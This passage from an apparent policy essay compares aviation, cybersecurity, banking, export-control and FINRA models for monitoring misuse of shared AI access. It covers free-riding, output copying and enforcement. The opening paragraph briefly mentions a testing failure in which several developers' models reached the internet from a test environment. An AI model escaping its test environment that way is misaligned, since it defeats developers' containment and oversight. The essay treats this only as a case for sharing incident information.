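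ASIAS looks for hazards that affect many airlines and doesn't judge individual events. A monitor of end use has to decide whether a particular recipient broke its promise, so although it could borrow ASIAS's arrangements for storing data, it could not promise never to punish anyone. The no-blame approach would suit a narrower exchange of information about accidents in testing, such as the failure that let four developers' models reach the internet from Irregular's test environments.

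### Members who only listen

US industries started to form information sharing and analysis centres after a presidential directive in 1998, and the banks' centre opened the following year. Members send in attack indicators, usually with a colour label for how widely recipients may share them. Recipients can't share anything marked red outside the exchange, but anyone may publish information marked clear. Some centres also let members report anonymously, which helps a bank that doesn't want its competitors to know it has been hacked.

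Centres rarely publish how much each member contributes. The best public evidence comes from a related government programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, which the US Department of Homeland Security opened to companies in 2016. By mid-2018, about 190 companies and other non-federal organisations were receiving its indicators, but only six (about 3%) were sending any back. However, a single sender could be an industry centre that passed on warnings from many members.

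The programme also depended heavily on one source for its indicators, which a count of members would not have shown. The department's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the programme fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency had stopped contributing.

Each member has a reason to free-ride, because receiving a warning takes almost no effort, while sending one takes staff time, needs a lawyer's approval and may reveal a breach. A group of six AI developers should find it easier to notice who stays silent than a programme with hundreds of members. The developers also have a commercial reason to contribute, since a copier blocked by only one supplier can move to another. The planned AI-ISAC would be more exposed to free-riding because its membership would be much broader.

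Developers could require each member to send a minimum number of indicators, but that would encourage members to send useless ones. It might work better for members to privately tell one another how many indicators each had sent and how many others had confirmed. Sharing evidence of misuse by invited testers would remain harder, because a supplier that reports such a tester admits that it chose badly.

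### Banks that share suspicions

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so a criminal who wants to avoid attention might deposit $9,000 at each of three banks. Each bank sees only one unremarkable deposit. The same problem arises when a recipient of AI access spreads its requests over several suppliers.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed in 2001, lets banks share information about customers they suspect of laundering money or financing terrorism. Each bank must first notify FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime agency, and renew the notice every year. Before sharing, it must check that the other bank has done the same. Banks may use the information to decide whether to file a report with the government, carry out a transaction, or open or keep an account.

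A bank that follows the rules for sharing information is immune from lawsuits over doing so, including claims that it broke a contract or should have told the customer. The bank that receives the information makes its own decision. An AI supplier would likewise have to make its own decision about a rival's indicator to limit its antitrust risk. Banks generally may not tell each other that they have filed a suspicious activity report, even when they can share the facts behind it.

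Thousands of financial institutions have registered under section 314(b), but there seems to be no public figure for how many crimes they have uncovered through it that one bank alone would have missed. Ansari considers anti-money-laundering rules the closest of his three comparisons. They rely on companies that already handle the transactions, and they operate in more than 200 jurisdictions. He takes this as evidence that customer checks are feasible on a large scale, but checks can be feasible without being successful. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system.

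#### When banks pooled the records themselves

In 2020, five Dutch banks set up a joint company, Transactie Monitoring Nederland, to search their combined business transactions for patterns. The company closely resembled an independent third party that holds several AI suppliers' records. It replaced customers' names with codes before combining the data, but the banks still decided in 2024 to end the joint monitoring, citing new EU money-laundering rules that would restrict the pooling.

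Singapore chose a narrower design. Since April 2024, six large banks have used COSMIC, a platform run by the country's monetary authority. A bank shares a customer's details only when the customer shows enough warning signs to cross a set threshold. AI suppliers could adopt a similar threshold without giving a central body all their logs. They would have to revise it regularly, as regulators do for banks, because users would learn to stay just below it.

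Banking is a good comparison for detection but a poor one for incentives. The law requires banks to look for money laundering, and regulators fine those that fail to do so, so a bank that helps a rival also makes its own compliance easier. No comparable law requires a developer to find out how a competitor used its model. Banks also mostly share suspicions about outsiders, while a supplier of safety access may have to report a fellow member. Section 314(b) could therefore serve more easily as a model for finding anonymous copiers than for handling a dispute between two developers.

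### Visiting the goods

Export officials have long dealt with buyers who promise one use and intend another. A company that wants a US licence to export sensitive equipment must say who will use it and for what. Officials may check the buyer before granting the licence, or visit after delivery to confirm the equipment is where it should be. During a visit, they can compare serial numbers with the shipping papers, look at what the equipment is doing and question the staff.

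The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security carried out roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year on exports in the early 2020s. The State Department runs a smaller programme for weapons, called Blue Lantern, in which about a quarter of completed checks have been unfavourable in some recent years. That share is not an estimate of how many exports buyers divert, because officials pick the cases that worry them, and a check can also fail because the buyer won't cooperate, an undeclared middleman appears or nobody can confirm the order. A monitor of AI access that investigated only suspicious recipients would also find a high rate of problems, so it should publish how it chose its cases.

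Inspectors need the host government's permission, which some governments have been slow to give. In October 2022 the Commerce Department set a 60-day deadline. If a government prevented a check for that long, the department could put the buyer on a list that restricts trade with it, and after another 60 days could move the buyer to a much stricter blacklist. That December the department removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the first list after completing checks on them, and moved nine Russian ones to the blacklist.

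This suggests that a deadline with an automatic consequence can work when the other side wants continued access. A contract for safety access could likewise provide for automatic suspension of the account if the recipient hasn't admitted an inspector within a fixed time. The supplier would not have to prove misuse first. A recipient with an innocent reason for delay would lose some testing time, which it could recover later.

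#### The machine and the copy

The comparison does not hold for inspections because model outputs, unlike machines, can be copied. If an inspector finds a machine bolted to the floor of the declared laboratory, the buyer hasn't sold it to a weapons factory. But a recipient of model outputs can show an inspector a properly secured folder and delete it in front of them while keeping another copy elsewhere. The inspector might find evidence of a copy but could never be sure that there wasn't one.

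Export checks therefore suit shared access to chips or computers installed at the recipient's site, which an inspector can count. They could also confirm that a recipient keeps model weights only on approved machines, but they couldn't rule out that someone has copied them. They offer little help with answers that have already left the supplier's servers.

Even physical goods can evade monitoring. Smugglers have moved restricted AI chips through shell companies and third countries, and an inspection can't show where a machine will be a month later. Export officials at least have criminal penalties to enforce their rules, which a private monitor of AI access would lack.

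### A private regulator with public powers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) supervises more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. It is a private non-profit funded by its members, which makes it attractive to AI companies that would prefer to regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis suggested it as the model for what became the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

FINRA is good at detecting schemes spread across several firms, which a single AI supplier can't do alone. A trader can place orders on one exchange to push a share price up, then profit on another, so each exchange sees only half of the scheme. FINRA looks for such patterns in orders and trades from across the market, which can amount to hundreds of billions of records on a busy day. In 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, allowed brokers to stop sending individual customers'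 names, addresses and years of birth to the main database of orders. Investigators can ask the broker for a name when they find something suspicious. AI suppliers could similarly give a monitor coded account numbers and provide a customer's name on request when the monitor finds something suspicious.

FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. These penalties are a serious threat because US law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA. By contrast, an AI developer that left the Standards Authority could keep selling its models.

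In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA could not expel Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was worried about a private body using government power without a government check. A voluntary AI consortium wouldn't have that constitutional problem, because it would have no government power. But it would lack FINRA's immunity from damages claims, and a company it expelled could sue the consortium's members under antitrust law.

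#### What happens after a finding

FINRA publishes the disciplinary histories of individual brokers, so outsiders can measure how employers respond to them. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied these records for 2005 to 2015. About 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of the advisers who lost their jobs found new ones in the industry within a year.

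Rival firms could look up all of these records before hiring. Some presumably hired an adviser anyway because they judged that the offence was minor or the adviser had reformed, and some may have cared more about the clients the adviser would bring. AI suppliers might likewise keep serving a recipient with a bad record if it paid well enough. Suppliers should therefore design the monitor so that each of them must explain any decision to keep an account open after a finding, and an auditor can check the explanations.
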